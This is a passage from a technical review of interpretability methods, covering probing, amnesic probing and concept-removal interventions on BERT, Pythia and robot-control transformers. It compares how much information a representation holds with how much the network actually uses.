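If R contains an exact copy of Z but the next layer gives the copy a weight of zero, the fraction is still 1. Conditioning on other variables won't reveal that Z has no effect.

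Action Chunking Transformers, which learn from demonstrations to control robots, come close to this. During training, an encoder compresses the next 100 demonstrated actions into a latent vector of 32 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the actions from this vector, camera images and the robot's joint positions. The training loss includes a penalty on the information in the latent. When the robot acts on its own, there is no demonstration to encode, so the model sets the latent to zero.

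The original paper reported that removing the encoder cut the average success rate on two simulated tasks from 35% to 2%. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, re-ran the comparison and did not find this drop. In ten pairs of training runs on the original images, success was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder (95% confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6).

Kang measured how much information the latent carried separately from how much it helped the decoder. For the information, Kang used the latent's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fixed normal distribution, which is an upper limit on the information it carries about its input. For the help to the decoder, Kang used the "z-advantage", the percentage by which the decoder's error falls when it receives the latent instead of zeros. On the original tasks, the z-advantage was close to zero at every penalty tested, from 0.001 to the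 default of 10.

In another test, a coin flip decided whether the robot handed over a cube high or low. The encoder received the demonstrated actions, which showed the outcome, but the decoder's images did not show it at first. At three settings of the penalty, a classifier identified the outcome from the latent's average value 57–73% of the time, yet the decoder gained little from the latent. By Fano's inequality, 73% accuracy requires at least 0.16 bits of information about the outcome.

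This is weaker evidence than it seems that the network ignores the information. The classifier read the average value, whereas the decoder received a random sample around it, and the noise may have hidden the difference. With only 50 demonstrations, 57% is also hard to distinguish from guessing. A researcher who wants to compare the information available with the information used should measure the activations that the next stage receives.

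Without the penalty, the classifier was always right and the z-advantage rose to 72%. The decoder used the latent during training, but the latent was zero when the robot acted, so the robot still could not use it. With a very small penalty, the latent reduced reconstruction error by 76–83%, yet the robots succeeded less often than those trained without an encoder.

### Removing grammatical number from BERT

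To find out whether a network uses Z, a researcher can alter the part of R that predicts Z and see whether the output changes as expected. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced such a test in *Amnesic Probing*, which removes information about Z from R and lets the network finish its computation. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much that property mattered to BERT's predictions.

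Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe with weights θ and deletes the component of the activations in that direction:

$$r' = r - \frac{\theta\,\theta^{\top} r}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

It then trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until linear probes fail.

Lasri and colleagues used this method on grammatical number in BERT. They chose a task that requires it, which was to pick the singular or plural form of a masked verb. They removed number from either the subject noun or the masked verb, one layer at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost:

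| Layer | Number removed from the noun | Number removed from the masked verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Deleting the same number of random directions cost at most 1 point in any of these layers.

The crossover suggests that BERT has copied the noun's number to other tokens by about layer 8. A linear probe can still read the number from the noun almost perfectly in layers 9 to 12, but removing it there makes no difference because BERT no longer uses that copy.

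The zeros for the masked verb in layers 7 and 8 probably have another cause. Probes could read the noun's number there too, but later layers may have copied it again from other words after the removal. This would explain why, in another experiment, blocking attention from the masked verb to the noun caused a drop of only about 10 points, whereas blocking every word's attention to the noun caused a drop of up to 40. Removing the information at one position therefore shows only whether the network needs that copy.

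### Damage to other information

A fall in accuracy proves little if the removal also destroys other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared three removal methods on BERT's word predictions, which were 94.1% accurate to begin with. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, based on the difference between class averages. LEACE makes the smallest change that leaves linear probes unable to predict Z. Each cell gives the accuracy after removing the property, then after removing as many random directions:

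| Method | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nullspace projection | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For the first two properties, nullspace projection did less harm than random deletion, so its large effect is not evidence that BERT uses those properties. Nullspace projection applied more than 760 projections for each property, whereas mean projection needed 41 and 45. This criticism applies less to the results of Lasri and colleagues, who also used nullspace projection, because they removed at most 70 of 768 directions and their random controls did almost no damage.

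Even a precise method can't separate variables that share a direction. If the directions of Z and W have a cosine similarity of ρ, deleting Z's direction leaves 1 − ρ² of the squared length of W's, which is 19% at ρ = 0.9. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, tested the extreme case in small networks where two features pointed in exactly opposite directions. Deleting one raised the error on the other from 0.020 to 0.046, and LEACE did little better, at 0.044.

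*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) offers a partial remedy, SPLICE, which removes the linear information about Z while preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen second variable. The researcher has to know which variable to protect, and the method can't work if that variable and Z share the same direction.

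### Changing the value instead of removing it

Removal can also be incomplete. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used separately trained probes to check interventions on the same verb task in BERT. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how fully it changed the subject's grammatical number and how well it preserved that of another noun. In the last layer, nullspace projection scored 0.33 for change and 0.78 for preservation. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to push a singular subject's activations to the plural side and vice versa, scored 1.00 and 0.72. No method was reliable in every layer.

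Part of the gap may come from the probes used to check the removal. Every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so activations with number information removed are unlike any the probes were trained on.

Changing Z also allows a more specific test. If BERT uses the subject's number, switching the encoded number should make BERT choose the other verb form, while general damage should only make its choices less reliable. With most settings, applying AlterRep to the last layer made BERT choose the wrong form nearly every time. The task-vector swap by Gibson and colleagues was the same kind of test.

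An intervention may produce the predicted answer by triggering pathways that real inputs never use. This can happen because interventions often create activations that the network would never produce, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

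Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways like this in four language models and made sure they stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then trained an intervention to switch the model's choice between "he" and "she". For the three most easily detected types of pathway, 81–100% of the intervention's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their natural range, compared with about 30% in one test of Qwen2.5-7B. Checking for out-of-range units can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its natural range, so these figures may be too low.

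### When an intervention has no effect

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed six Pythia models through training. From the first checkpoint tested, at step 1,000, linear probes could read the target variable almost perfectly. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Xun concludes that representations become readable before they affect behaviour.

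The experiment shows only that the network did not respond to the simple intervention Xun deliberately chose, a change in one direction at a single site. The network might have responded to a change in another direction or at several positions, since later layers need not use the direction that is best for reading the variable.

The effect of an intervention can depend heavily on where in the network it is made. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied small transformers that match nested brackets. They could partly decode the nesting depth from the activations, but removing it did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered it by 97 points. When they removed directions found by their probes from the vectors that control attention, attention to the correct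 bracket fell by 78 to 89 points. The network may therefore use some of this information to direct attention, but that test needs a comparison with random directions to rule out general damage.

### Low fractions from weak probes

A low fraction can also be misleading, because the network may use the information by reading Z in a way that the probe cannot. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear removal. For example, the earlier activation that is 0 in one class and +1 or −1 in the other has zero covariance with the class, so LEACE leaves it unchanged and a later layer could still use it.

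Samanta and colleagues found that networks can hold information their outputs don't report. They trained networks to stop reporting a feature, which lowered the output's detection score to 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single bias value raised the score to 0.815. When training could also change the encoder, restoring the bias no longer helped and a linear probe's score fell to 0.511, but more flexible probes could still detect traces of the feature.

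We can also detect a weak probe by applying Fano's inequality to the network's own answers. If a network picks the correct chain from 64 equally likely ones 90% of the time, and all its information about the chain has to pass through R, the fraction is at least 82%. A probe that gives a fraction of 20% has missed most of the information.

### Combining the two measurements

The table assumes that the researcher has compared the intervention with random changes of the same size.

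| Fraction | Effect of changing Z in R | What the results support | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Output changes as predicted | The network uses Z here, or a variable that shares its directions | Vary Z and W independently, and check that the altered activations are natural |
| High | None | Z is readable, but the network may not need this copy for this task | Confirm that the change was complete, then intervene on other positions and layers |
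| Low | Output changes as predicted | The probe probably missed information, or the intervention changed something else | Train a stronger probe, and measure what else changed |
| Low | None | There is no evidence that R carries Z or that the network uses it here | Try a stronger probe and other positions before concluding that Z is absent |
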